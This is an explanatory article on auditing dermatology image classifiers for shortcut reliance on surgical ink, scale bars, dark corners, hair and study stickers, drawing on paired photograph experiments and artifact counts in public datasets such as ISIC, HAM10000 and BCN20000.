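# Auditing skin lesion classifiers for reliance on ink, rulers, hair, image borders and skin tone

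## Skin lesion classifiers and the things in the picture that are not disease

A skin lesion classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a spot on the skin and returns a diagnosis, usually as probabilities, such as 0.8 for melanoma and 0.2 for a harmless mole. Researchers build these programs to help doctors find skin cancer early. The program uses the whole photograph, which often shows things other than the lesion, such as a surgeon's pen mark, a ruler, hairs, gel bubbles or the black ring of the lens. These are called artifacts. If an artifact appears more often with cancer in the photographs used to train a classifier, the classifier can learn to predict cancer from the artifact. Researchers call this a shortcut. An audit is a systematic search for shortcuts in a collection of images or a finished classifier.

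### Melanoma and its look-alikes

Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the skin's pigment cells. Other skin cancers are more common, but melanoma causes 75% of deaths from skin tumours, according to *BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024), which describes a large image collection from Barcelona. Surgeons can cure melanoma with a simple excision if they catch it early, but it resembles several harmless growths, above all the nevus, or ordinary mole, which is a benign growth of the same cells. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes nevi as usually symmetric in colour and structure and melanomas as usually chaotic, though there are exceptions. Melanoma can also be confused with seborrheic keratosis, a benign wart-like growth of older skin. An inflamed relative of this growth can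 look so much like melanoma that doctors often remove it to rule melanoma out.

A biopsy, in which a doctor removes all or part of a lesion and sends it to a pathologist, settles most doubtful cases. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* estimates that doctors perform dozens of unnecessary biopsies for every melanoma they find. A useful classifier would reduce that number without missing cancers.

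Skin lesion classifiers use two kinds of image. Clinical images are ordinary photographs of the skin. Dermoscopic images are magnified photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a lens with its own light that shows structures below the skin's surface. Some dermatoscopes need a layer of fluid or gel between the lens and the skin, while others use polarized light instead.

### How a classifier learns, and how researchers score it

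Most skin classifiers are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that are set during training. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues trained their baseline networks in the usual way. They started with six networks that had already learned to recognise everyday objects from ImageNet, a large bank of ordinary photographs. They resized each skin image to the network's input size, flipped, cropped and recoloured copies at random, and showed the networks rare diagnoses as often as common ones. For each image, the network gives every diagnosis a probability. The training procedure then computes a penalty called the cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. It adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next batch of images.

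This penalty allows shortcuts because it depends only on the label and the probability, not on where in the picture the evidence lay. If a ruler in the corner helps to predict the label, weights that respond to the ruler lower the penalty just as well as weights that respond to the lesion.

Researchers test the trained classifier on images that they held back from training. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it clears. The classifier outputs a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a lesion. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random malignant image above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1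 is perfect.

Plain accuracy is misleading when cancer is rare. *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 challenge set, in which 584 of 33,126 images show a melanoma. A program that always answered "benign" would be 98.2% accurate on this set but would miss every melanoma. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, would be 50%.

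None of these scores can expose a shortcut if the held-back images come from the same clinics as the training images. They contain the same rulers and ink, so the shortcut still works and raises the score. This is why auditors put so much weight on external data, meaning images from a hospital, camera or population that played no part in training.

### The image collections

Most audits draw on a handful of public collections:

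- The ISIC archive, which the International Skin Imaging Collaboration runs, pools dermoscopic images from many hospitals. Tschandl and colleagues counted 13,786 in February 2018; the figure in *MST-AI*, a paper of July 2025, is over 80,000.
- The ISIC 2019 challenge set has 25,331 training and 8,238 test images, all dermoscopic. ISIC names HAM10000, BCN20000 and a set from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York as its sources.
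- The ISIC 2020 challenge set has 33,126 dermoscopic training images of 2,056 patients, from hospitals in New York, Barcelona, Vienna, Brisbane and Sydney.
- HAM10000 has 10,015 dermoscopic images from the Medical University of Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland.
- BCN20000 has 18,946 dermoscopic images of 5,583 lesions, from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona between 2010 and 2016.
- Derm7pt has about 1,000 cases from the *Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy*, a teaching atlas, with clinical and dermoscopic images.
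- PH2 has 200 dermoscopic images from the Pedro Hispano Hospital in Portugal: 80 nevi, 80 atypical nevi and 40 melanomas, by the count in *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*.
- Fitzpatrick17k has 16,577 clinical images of 114 skin conditions from two online atlases, with labels for Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-point scale of how skin reacts to sun.
- Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) has 656 clinical images of 570 patients at Stanford University clinics between 2010 and 2020.

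ISIC 2019 includes HAM10000 and BCN20000, so neither can serve as external data for a classifier trained on it. ISIC 2020 is at best partly independent, because Vienna and Barcelona also contributed to it, although the Vienna team left out lesions that were already in the 2018 and 2019 sets.

The datasets' labels also differ in reliability. Every diagnosis in DDI was confirmed by biopsy. In HAM10000, pathologists confirmed more than half of the lesions, and the other labels come from follow-up, expert consensus or in vivo confocal microscopy. The Fitzpatrick17k labels had no such confirmation. According to *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024), two dermatologists examined 504 of its images and found 69.0% clearly diagnostic of the stated disease and 3.4% mislabelled. Fitzpatrick17k also contains many near-duplicates, and *When Annotation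 Patterns Are Learned* (2026) keeps only 11,394 of the 16,577 images after removing them.

### How the artifacts get into the picture

Artifacts come from routine clinical work. Before an operation, a doctor marks the skin around the lesion with a violet marker so that the surgeon removes the right one. Ink therefore tends to appear beside lesions that someone has already decided to remove. Doctors use rulers to record a lesion's size, and they are most likely to do so when its size or growth worries them. Both ink and rulers can therefore reflect a doctor's suspicion, which is a very good predictor of cancer.

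Counts from Rotemberg and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well a classifier could do by relying on ink or rulers. All 584 melanomas in ISIC 2020 were biopsied, but only 1,424 of the 32,542 benign lesions were, since doctors watched the others or judged them harmless by eye. If every biopsied lesion carried a visible mark, a program that looked only for the mark would catch every melanoma and clear 95.6% of the benign lesions, for an AUROC of about 0.98. Real ink and rulers surely track biopsy much less consistently than this, but a program could potentially gain a lot from them, which is why researchers went on to photograph the same moles with and without ink.

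Other artifacts have less to do with suspicion and more with who took the picture and with what equipment:

- Stickers mark lesions in some research studies. If a study enrols only people with harmless moles, every sticker ends up beside a benign lesion.
- Gel bubbles come from the fluid under the lens. Rosendahl, who took the Queensland images himself, used hand-wash gel or ultrasound gel.
- Hair is simply there. Tschandl and colleagues threw out images with obstructing bubbles but kept the hairy ones on purpose, because that is how skin looks in practice.
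- Colour casts come from lighting, film and cameras. The Vienna collection reaches back to slides from before digital photography, and a dermatologist corrected the images with a visible yellow or green hue by hand.

Dark borders appear because a dermatoscope has a round lens and a photograph is rectangular. The device, the zoom and any later cropping determine whether a black ring or dark corners remain. About 20% of the BCN20000 images have a dark frame. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues expected it to bias their models, so they wrote a program to crop it out. All six networks had higher balanced accuracy on the cropped images, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. This is weak evidence, because each gain was smaller than the spread between repeated runs on different parts of the data.

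A border can also predict a diagnosis because it can reveal which camera took the picture. One of Vienna's cameras belongs to a follow-up programme for patients with many moles, which produces many images of moles that stayed harmless for years. If a camera photographs mostly benign moles, any feature that identifies the camera is a clue to "benign". Images without artifacts are the minority. *Federated generative prompt learning with vision foundation models* reports 4,732 clean images among the 25,331 in ISIC 2019.

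### Four claims about one ruler

"The classifier is fooled by rulers" can mean at least four things: that rulers correlate with the diagnosis in the data, that the network encodes rulers, that it uses them, or that its use of them harms patients elsewhere. Each claim needs different evidence, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. Doctors at a hospital place a ruler beside lesions that worry them, so 30% of the photographed melanomas have a ruler beside them, compared with only 5% of the photographed moles. One patient has a harmless mole, which a cautious doctor photographed with a ruler. The classifier's threshold for recommending a biopsy is 0.5.

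Rulers correlate with melanoma in this hospital's photographs, which anyone can establish by counting, without a classifier. A network may not have learned this correlation. For example, resizing the photographs to the network's input size might blur the thin tick marks until the ruler is undetectable.

A network with sharper input can *encode* the ruler, meaning that its internal numbers differ between pictures with and without one, and a small second program can tell from those numbers alone whether a ruler is present. Yet the last step, which turns the internal numbers into a diagnosis, may give that information no weight. In that case, erasing the ruler from the photograph of the harmless mole leaves the score at 0.10. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review of October 2026, covers evidence that demographic information can remain strongly encoded in a diagnostic network's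 features even when nobody supplied it.

Suppose instead that the mole scores 0.30 with the ruler and 0.10 without it. The mole itself has not changed, so the network relies on the ruler in the strict sense that its output changes when the feature changes. Both scores are under 0.5, so the patient goes home either way. This reliance may even make the classifier more accurate on average at this hospital, because rulers are correlated with melanoma there.

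Reliance on rulers causes harm when a clinic uses them differently from the clinics that supplied the training images and the difference moves a score across the threshold. At a clinic that measures every lesion, every harmless mole's score rises by 0.20, so a mole that should have scored 0.35 scores 0.55 and is biopsied unnecessarily. The result is worse at a clinic that never uses rulers, where a melanoma that would have scored 0.60 with a ruler scores 0.40 and a doctor who trusts the program does nothing.

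Harm is also the hardest of the four to attribute to a single artifact. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the balanced accuracy of the best algorithm in the ISIC 2019 challenge fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a set closer to real practice. Combalia and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, found that the top 25 algorithms classified 47.1% of images from unfamiliar disease categories as malignant, which in a clinic would lead to many needless biopsies. These are large failures, but the diseases, cameras and imaging habits all changed at once, so the totals cannot separate their effects.

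### How current classifiers do on realistic cases

Recent models can separate benign from malignant lesions well when their training and test images come from the same collection. Yuceyalcin, Yilmaz and Temelkuran (2026), in *A Hierarchical Benchmark of Foundation Models for Dermatology*, tested ten foundation models (large networks that first learn from a broad pool of images and then adapt to a task) on dermoscopic images from Türkiye. The training and test images came from different patients in the same collection. The best model reached a weighted F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, of 97.5% for benign against malignant, but no model reached 70% on 40 lesion subtypes.

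Anriot and colleagues set a harder test in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, which *JAMA Dermatology* published in June 2026. They gathered 1,117 cases, deliberately including rare and difficult lesions and keeping the uneven image quality of everyday practice. Each case had a patient history, at least one ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. Against 652 physicians they ran an older convolutional network (the standard image network of the 2010s) and two versions of PanDerm, a dermatology foundation model. One version saw only the dermoscopic image, and the other also had the ordinary photograph and the patient's data. The task was to choose among nine diagnostic categories, and Dermatology Times' *Real-World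 Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) gives these accuracies:

| Reader or system | Accuracy, nine categories |
|---|---|
| Physicians with over 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| All physicians, average | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
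| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |

On the simpler question of benign or malignant, the image-only PanDerm outperformed the physicians' consensus, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.78 and a specificity of 94% against 65%. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82. If that is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, its sensitivity was only about 70%, so it classified roughly three in ten malignant lesions as benign. The same calculation gives the physicians, whose balanced accuracy was 0.65, a sensitivity of 65%. Yet Dermatology Times reports that they were more sensitive than the model, so their figures probably come from different averages.

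PanDerm scored about six points lower when it was given the extra photographs and patient data. Anriot and colleagues, whom McNulty (2026) quotes in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, think the likely reason is that the model had learned from close-up photographs and the test photographs were more distant and complex. If they are right, a change in how people took the pictures, with no change in the disease, was enough to make the model less accurate. They also noticed that many of the cancers both versions missed were on the hands and feet, and suspect that public training sets contain too few melanomas from there. ISIC 2020, for example, has five from palms and soles among its 584. The readers in the study were mostly French and the patients largely of European origin, with darker skin under-represented, so the accuracies may not hold in clinics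 that see other patients.

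## The same lesion photographed with and without ink, scale bars and dark borders

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier relies on an artifact is to compare its scores for the same lesion with and without the artifact. Dermatologists at Heidelberg University did this for surgical ink, scale bars (the small millimetre rulers in many dermoscopic images) and dark corners. They tested commercial software that clinics can buy, so their results are relevant to real patients, but nobody outside the company can inspect its training images.

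### Surgical ink

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a convolutional network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They made three sets of images from 130 melanocytic lesions, of which 107 were benign nevi and 23 were melanomas. The first set showed the lesions on unmarked skin. For the second, they photographed the same lesions with gentian violet surgical marker on the skin. For the third, they cropped out the marks by hand and centred the image on the lesion.

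The network gave each image a probability of melanoma. The last column of the table follows from the specificity and the number of nevi.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Nevi wrongly flagged, of 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 | 17 |
| Marked with ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 | 58 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 | 3 |

Ink raised the network's melanoma probabilities, which changed its classification of at least 41 harmless moles from "benign" to "malignant". The network already caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink, and it caught all 23 with ink.

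The AUROC fell much less than the specificity because it depends only on how the lesions are ranked, while specificity depends on how many nevi stay below the fixed threshold for flagging a lesion. If ink added exactly 0.3 to every lesion's score, the ranking and the AUROC would not change, but many nevi would cross the threshold. Ink came fairly close to this pattern, though it also changed the ranking somewhat. A study that reported only the AUROC would have made the ink problem look minor.

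The network raised 3 false alarms on the cropped images and 17 on the unmarked ones, so cropping probably did more than remove the ink. Cropping also removes surrounding skin and makes the lesion larger in the frame, and either change could have helped. The effect of ink is therefore the difference between the marked and unmarked sets, and the cropped set is better seen as a test of a remedy. A later section covers whether cropping and other remedies hold up on external data.

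Winkler, Fink and colleagues also made heat maps with a gradient method, which estimates how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output. The maps linked the violet marks to the false alarms. The team suggested that marks had been more common beside melanomas in the training images, and that the network had learned to associate the two. This is plausible given how ink gets into pictures, but the study could not test it.

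### Why a pair supports a causal claim

An auditor could instead compare the average scores of photographs that happen to contain ink with those of other photographs that do not. The inked lesions would probably score higher, but they would also be the ones that had worried a doctor, so many of the higher scores would be correct. The auditor could not separate the effect of the ink from the effect of the disease.

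Pairs solve this problem. Write *f* for the classifier, which turns an image into a score. For lesion *i*, the effect of ink is

*dᵢ* = *f*(lesion *i* with ink) − *f*(lesion *i* without ink).

The diagnosis, patient and skin tone are the same in both photographs, so they cannot explain the difference *dᵢ* between the two outputs. Averaging *dᵢ* over all the lesions gives the average effect of ink on the output for those lesions. This effect is reliance in the strict sense. Measuring it does not require access to the network's internals, so the method works on closed commercial products.

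However, the angle, distance and pressure on the skin all shift a little between photographs of the same lesion, which may change the score. Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, in *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis against variations*, measured this effect in Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial network from the German firm FotoFinder. They took 2,744 images of 385 lesions, varying the zoom, rotating the camera in steps of 90 degrees and sometimes repeating the same shot. The score moved by 0.102 on average, and the predicted class changed in 7.5% of images.

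That figure gives a rough noise floor for any test that photographs a lesion twice. Ink changed the classifier's answer for at least 38% of the nevi, about five times the noise floor. The changes were also overwhelmingly in one direction, whereas random differences between photographs should raise the scores of some moles and lower those of others. Inconsistent re-photographing therefore cannot plausibly explain the ink result.

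### Scale bars

Adding the artifact by computer avoids re-photographing the lesion and leaves every pixel outside the added object unchanged. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) did this in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* to test Moleanalyzer-Pro, which by then had been trained on more than 150,000 images. They overlaid scale bars from different manufacturers on images of 130 lesions, again 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. The six sets with bars and one without totaled 910 images.

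Without a scale bar, the network reached a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUROC of 0.953. Two of the six bars caused no significant loss of specificity, but the other four cut it to between 0% and 43.9%. Even at 43.9%, the network flagged 60 of the 107 nevi, compared with 13 when there was no bar. Sensitivity did not change significantly with any bar and stayed between 87% and 95.7%.

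With the bar that reduced specificity to 0%, the network flagged all 107 nevi. Since its sensitivity never exceeded 95.7%, it still missed at least one melanoma with that bar, and that melanoma must have scored lower than every nevus. So the bar raised the scores and also changed the order of the lesions, which is what the AUROC measures. Two bars lowered the AUROC significantly, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is close to chance.

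The result of a ruler test on this network depends on which manufacturer's scale bar is used. A test with only one of the two harmless bars would have cleared the product despite its failures with the worst ones. The study does not explain why some bars were harmless. Certain designs may have been common in the training images, or a bar's colour or position may matter, but these are guesses.

A network could also respond differently to a digitally overlaid ruler than to a real one. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021) reports that the Heidelberg team checked this and found no statistically significant difference between overlaid rulers and rulers on the skin.

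### Dark corners

Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021), in *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, ran the same kind of test on dark corners. They collected photographs without dark corners of 233 lesions, 60 malignant and 173 benign, and made three altered versions of each, with small, medium and large dark corners. They ran all 932 images, including the originals, through Moleanalyzer-Pro and counted a score above 0.5 as malignant.

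Small and medium dark corners made little difference to the network's performance. On the untouched photographs, its sensitivity was 90.0%, its specificity 96.5% and its AUROC 0.961. Large corners raised its malignancy scores. It caught 58 of the 60 malignant lesions instead of 54, a gain that was not statistically significant, but false alarms rose from 6 to 21 of the 173 benign lesions, reducing specificity to 87.9%. The AUROC was practically unchanged at 0.962.

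This is almost the pure upward shift described above for ink. A clinic whose dermatoscope always produced large dark corners could largely undo it by raising the threshold, but this would not work for a clinic with several devices, because a threshold that suits one device's images would be wrong for another's.

Large borders pushed this product's score towards "malignant", although a border can suggest "benign" when it reveals which camera was used. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) offers similar evidence for a research network. Adding artificial dark corners to the training images improved the network's performance, mainly by helping it recognise benign lesions. The paper's interpretation is that the network had learned to ignore the corners instead of treating them as a sign of melanoma. This evidence is weaker than a paired test, because changing the training images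 changes the whole network.

### From the experiment to the clinic

Every lesion in the marked set had ink beside it, whereas in a clinic only some do. If a share *q* of a clinic's benign lesions have ink, and ink affects the classifier there as it did in Heidelberg, specificity would be about 84.1 − 38.3*q* percent. That is about 80% with ink on one benign lesion in ten and 69% with ink on four in ten. The overall specificity can hide the false-alarm rate on marked benign lesions, which would still be 54%.

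The small number of melanomas limits what these studies can establish about missed cancers. With only 23 melanomas, each one accounts for more than four percentage points of sensitivity, and the 95% confidence interval for the 100% sensitivity on marked lesions extends down to 85.7%. The artifacts in all three studies also tended to raise scores. None of the studies tested an artifact that accompanies benign lesions in training, such as a sticker from a study of harmless moles. Such an artifact could lower a melanoma's score and lead a doctor to leave the cancer in place.

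The Heidelberg lesions may also have been easy to classify. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei ran their own network on the ink photographs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.990 on the unmarked set, which they attributed to clear diagnostic features. Clear-cut nevi normally get low scores, so an artifact has to raise the score a lot to cause a false alarm. Ambiguous moles score closer to the threshold, so a smaller increase might be enough.

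The test used only gentian violet ink, so the results may not apply to other colours. They also may not describe the product as it is sold now, because its maker could have retrained it since.

The Heidelberg team advised doctors to keep ink and scale bars out of images meant for a network, but allowed scale bars where specific measures counteract their effect. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei doubted that every dermatologist would change habits, and thought that giving up these visual aids might make doctors less accurate.

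### Repeating the test on other networks

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei came closest to repeating the experiment. They could not retrain the commercial network because the model and its images are proprietary, so they trained a substitute on 35,574 public ISIC images. They deliberately skewed this data by deleting the benign images with ink and adding 20 randomly altered copies of each malignant image with ink. They trained a second network on data similarly skewed for rulers. On the Heidelberg lesions, ink lowered the first network's AUROC from 0.990 to 0.902, averaged over six training runs. Overlaid rulers lowered the second network's AUROC from 0.999 to 0.831.

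This shows that an imbalance in the training images is enough to produce the Heidelberg effect, but not that one caused it in the commercial product, because the researchers chose the amount of skew to reproduce a similar level of bias. It also doesn't show how strongly a network would react to ink after training on the ISIC images as they are.

Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl (2022), in *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts*, came closer to that question and found much smaller effects. They made templates of artifacts common in HAM10000, PH2 and Derm7pt and pasted them onto test images. They trained three networks on HAM10000: ResNet-34, which classifies the whole image; Faster R-CNN, which draws a box around the lesion; and Mask R-CNN, which also traces its outline.

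The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many of a program's positive calls are correct as it catches more of the cases. With artifacts on every test image, this area fell by 0.030 for ResNet-34, 0.045 for Faster R-CNN and 0.011 for Mask R-CNN. The losses became significant only when at least 40% of the images carried artifacts. Performance also dropped when the researchers pasted the artifacts onto only one class of lesion during training, which agrees with the skewed-data experiment.

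Differences in the training images, the artifacts and the performance measure could explain the gap between these small losses and a specificity of 0%. A measure that summarizes performance over all thresholds can stay nearly level while specificity at one fixed threshold falls sharply, as it did with the dark corners. Mask R-CNN's smaller loss suggests that tracing a lesion helps a network ignore the area around it, but this evidence comes from one dataset and one set of templates.

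Published comparisons of ink, scale bars and dark corners on commercial classifiers seem to end in 2021. No published test from 2022 to 2026 appears to have repeated them on a newer approved product, though one could exist in a less visible place. The newer work on commercial software measures consistency. Besides the Heidelberg re-photographing study, ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions* describes a clinical study that put five consecutive photographs of each of 116 lesions through two commercial networks. Neither study varied ink, scale bars or borders. Experiments that add ink dots to images for large multimodal models, which handle both text and images, belong with the tests of what a network encodes.

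## How often artifacts appear in public datasets, and with which diagnoses

Whether a network can learn a shortcut from the public collections depends on how often each artifact appears and with which diagnoses. The collections came with diagnoses but no record of rulers or ink, so several teams went through the images and labelled the artifacts.

### Who labelled the images

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, hand-labelled 2,594 images from the ISIC 2018 challenge and 872 dermoscopic images from the *Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy* for seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink, and coloured patches stuck to the skin. They did not report how well labellers agreed. Other researchers still use this small set of labels. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering image networks, lists *insufficient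 data* for ISIC as a limitation.

The team also trained one detector network per artifact on the ISIC labels. On other ISIC images, the detectors' AUROC ranged from 0.853 for gel bubbles to 0.982 for rulers and patches. On the atlas, the ruler detector's AUROC fell to 0.703 and the ink detector's to 0.757, so these detectors produce much worse labels on images from a new source.

In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) used detectors trained on the 2018 labels to label artifacts in 20,602 images from ISIC 2019. They left out basal and squamous cell carcinomas, so the task was to distinguish melanoma from benign lesions. The detectors probably made more mistakes on the 2019 set because it includes the Barcelona images, which the 2018 set does not.

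Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, relied on one trained annotator with more than four years' experience of the ISIC collection. The annotator labelled 1,000 benign and 1,000 malignant photographs. The team measured agreement between annotators on a small subsample with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

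where *pₒ* is the share of images on which two people agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by luck. Suppose each person sees a ruler in a quarter of the images. They would agree on 62.5% of images by luck, so a kappa of 0.7 would mean that they actually agreed on about 89%. The team's average kappa was just over 0.7. Agreement was best on rulers and worst on a mixed category called "other".

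ISIC 2019 has two further sets of labels. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, used labels for seven artifacts that Frederik Pahde, a member of their team, had made earlier. They report no agreement figure for these labels. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, made masks showing exactly which pixels belong to an artifact. They drew the ink and dark border masks by hand. For hair and rulers, a network called ChimeraNet drafted the masks and annotators corrected them where necessary. Three reviewers then checked the ink masks and two checked the border masks. Senior investigators helped settle disagreements, but the team did not publish how often reviewers had disagreed.

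The corrections mattered because ChimeraNet's masks only partly matched the true ones. On HAM10000 it classified 98.23% of pixels correctly, but its Jaccard index, the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the area covered by either, was only 0.65. Pixel accuracy can be high even when a program misses many hairs and ruler ticks, because they take up so few pixels.

### Three teams, three ruler counts

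Yousefzadeh, Esfahanian and colleagues (2025), in *GraphDerm*, screened all of ISIC 2019 by hand and removed every image that showed a ruler, so that they could paste artificial rulers onto the rest. This left 19,627 of the 25,331 images, which implies that about 5,704 had rulers.

In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) studied coloured patches in a smaller pool of ISIC images. The table lists their figure with the others. A dash means the team did not count the artifact or gave no separate figure for it.

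| Labels | Images | Dark border | Ruler | Ink | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pahde, as used by Rane and colleagues | 25,331, ISIC 2019 | 795 (3.1%) | 260 (1.0%) | – | 184 (0.7%) |
| Wegley and colleagues | 25,331, ISIC 2019 | 9,187 (36.3%) | 3,445 (13.6%) | 621 (2.5%) | – |
| Yousefzadeh and colleagues | 25,331, ISIC 2019 | – | about 5,704 (22.5%) | – | – |
| Mikołajczyk and colleagues | 2,000, ISIC 2019 and 2020, half malignant | 308 (15.4%) | 498 (24.9%) | – | – |
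| Rieger and colleagues | 21,654, ISIC | – | – | – | about 9,700 (45%) |

The first three rows describe the same photographs, yet the largest ruler count is 22 times the smallest, probably because the teams defined rulers differently. Yousefzadeh and colleagues had reason to discard anything that resembled a ruler, because any they missed would have spoiled their training data. Pahde may have labelled only prominent rulers or one particular kind. The dark border counts differ for a similar reason. Pahde's category is the view through a microscope lens, while Wegley and colleagues included faint shadows in the corners.

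These differences affect any audit that uses the labels. If an auditor labeled Pahde's 260 images "ruler" and all the others "no ruler", about 3,200 images in the "no ruler" group (about one in eight) would contain rulers, going by the count from Wegley and colleagues. The audit would then underestimate the effect of rulers on a classifier that reacted to all of them.

### Measuring the tie between an artifact and a diagnosis

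An artifact's prevalence alone does not create a shortcut. If a ruler appeared in 20% of melanomas and 20% of nevi, its presence would not help a network distinguish them. The association between an artifact and a diagnosis can be measured in several ways. In an invented collection that illustrates how these measures differ, rulers appear in 80 of 200 melanomas and 80 of 800 nevi.

| Invented example | Ruler | No ruler | Total |
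|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Nevus | 80 | 720 | 800 |

The most direct measure is the share of melanomas among images with and without the artifact. Melanomas make up 80 of the 160 images with rulers (50%) and 120 of the 840 without (14%).

The odds ratio compares the odds that a ruler appears in images of each diagnosis. The odds are 80 to 120 among the melanomas and 80 to 720 among the nevi, so the odds ratio is (80/120) / (80/720) = 6. A value of 1 means no association between the artifact and the diagnosis, and a value below 1 means that the artifact is more common in nevi.

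The correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no tie. For two yes-or-no variables it is

*r* = (80 × 720 − 80 × 120) / √(160 × 840 × 200 × 800) ≈ 0.33.

Several of the audits report Spearman correlations, which for yes-or-no data are the same number.

The odds ratio is better for comparing collections because it does not depend on how common melanoma is. Suppose the doctors in the example still include a ruler in 40% of melanoma images and 10% of nevus images, but only 20 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas. The odds ratio is still 6, but the correlation falls to 0.14 and melanomas make up only 7.5% of the ruler images.

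The correlation between an artifact and a diagnosis is also small whenever the artifact is rare, even if the two are strongly associated. Rane and colleagues report a correlation of 0.18 between Pahde's ruler label and melanoma. Only 260 images in ISIC 2019 have the ruler label, while 4,522, about 18% of the dataset, show a melanoma. A correlation of 0.18 therefore requires roughly 85% of the ruler images to show a melanoma, which gives an odds ratio near 30.

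### Which artifacts accompany which diagnoses

Mikołajczyk and colleagues published the clearest counts by diagnosis. The odds ratios in the table are calculated from their counts, and a value above 1 means the artifact is more common in malignant images.

| Artifact | Of 1,000 benign | Of 1,000 malignant | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark frame or corners | 57 | 251 | 5.5 |
| Other (gel, ink, patches, dates, dust) | 201 | 402 | 2.7 |
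| Ruler | 211 | 287 | 1.5 |
| Short or shaved hair | 45 | 51 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary hair | 467 | 444 | 0.9 |
| Dense hair | 110 | 50 | 0.4 |
| No artifact at all | 269 | 141 | 0.4 |

The detector labels from 2022 show associations in the same directions as these counts. In their training images, Bissoto and colleagues found correlations with melanoma of 0.14 for rulers, 0.12 for dark corners and about 0.05 for gel bubbles. Hair (−0.10) and patches (−0.14) were more common in benign images. Gel borders were not correlated with melanoma.

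The correlation for ink was only 0.02. Ink is rare, but that doesn't explain the low figure, because the correlation would be about 0.3 if every inked lesion were a melanoma. The Heidelberg researchers suspected that ink had been more common beside melanomas in the commercial network's training images. If so, those images differed from the public ones, from which a network would learn little association between ink and melanoma. This fits with the later experiment in which Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had to delete and copy images to give their network a similar bias.

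The ruler figures are harder to reconcile. Mikołajczyk and colleagues' counts give an odds ratio of 1.5. Rieger and colleagues report rulers in 13% of cancerous and 5% of benign images, which gives 2.8, though they call this count very rough. Pahde's much smaller set gives about 30. The figures may differ because a particular clinic's ruler, used mostly beside suspicious lesions, is a far stronger clue than rulers in general. In the Heidelberg tests, a network could react very differently to different manufacturers' scale bars, so an audit should perhaps label rulers by type.

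### Why the coloured patches are on benign lesions

Coloured patches are more strongly associated with diagnosis than any other artifact covered here. Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 ISIC images. About half of the 19,372 images of benign lesions contained a patch, and none of the 2,282 images of malignant lesions did.

The patches come from the Study of Nevi in Children, which photographed the moles of American schoolchildren and whose images entered the ISIC archive. Melanoma is extremely rare in children, so practically every patch appears beside a harmless mole. The patch had nothing to do with a doctor's opinion of the lesion, but it indicates that the patient was a child in that study.

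The odds ratio breaks down here because one of the counts is zero. The correlation is about −0.31, no stronger than in the invented ruler example, even though every lesion with a patch in this collection is benign. Many benign images have no patch, so the absence of a patch is much weaker evidence about the diagnosis than its presence.

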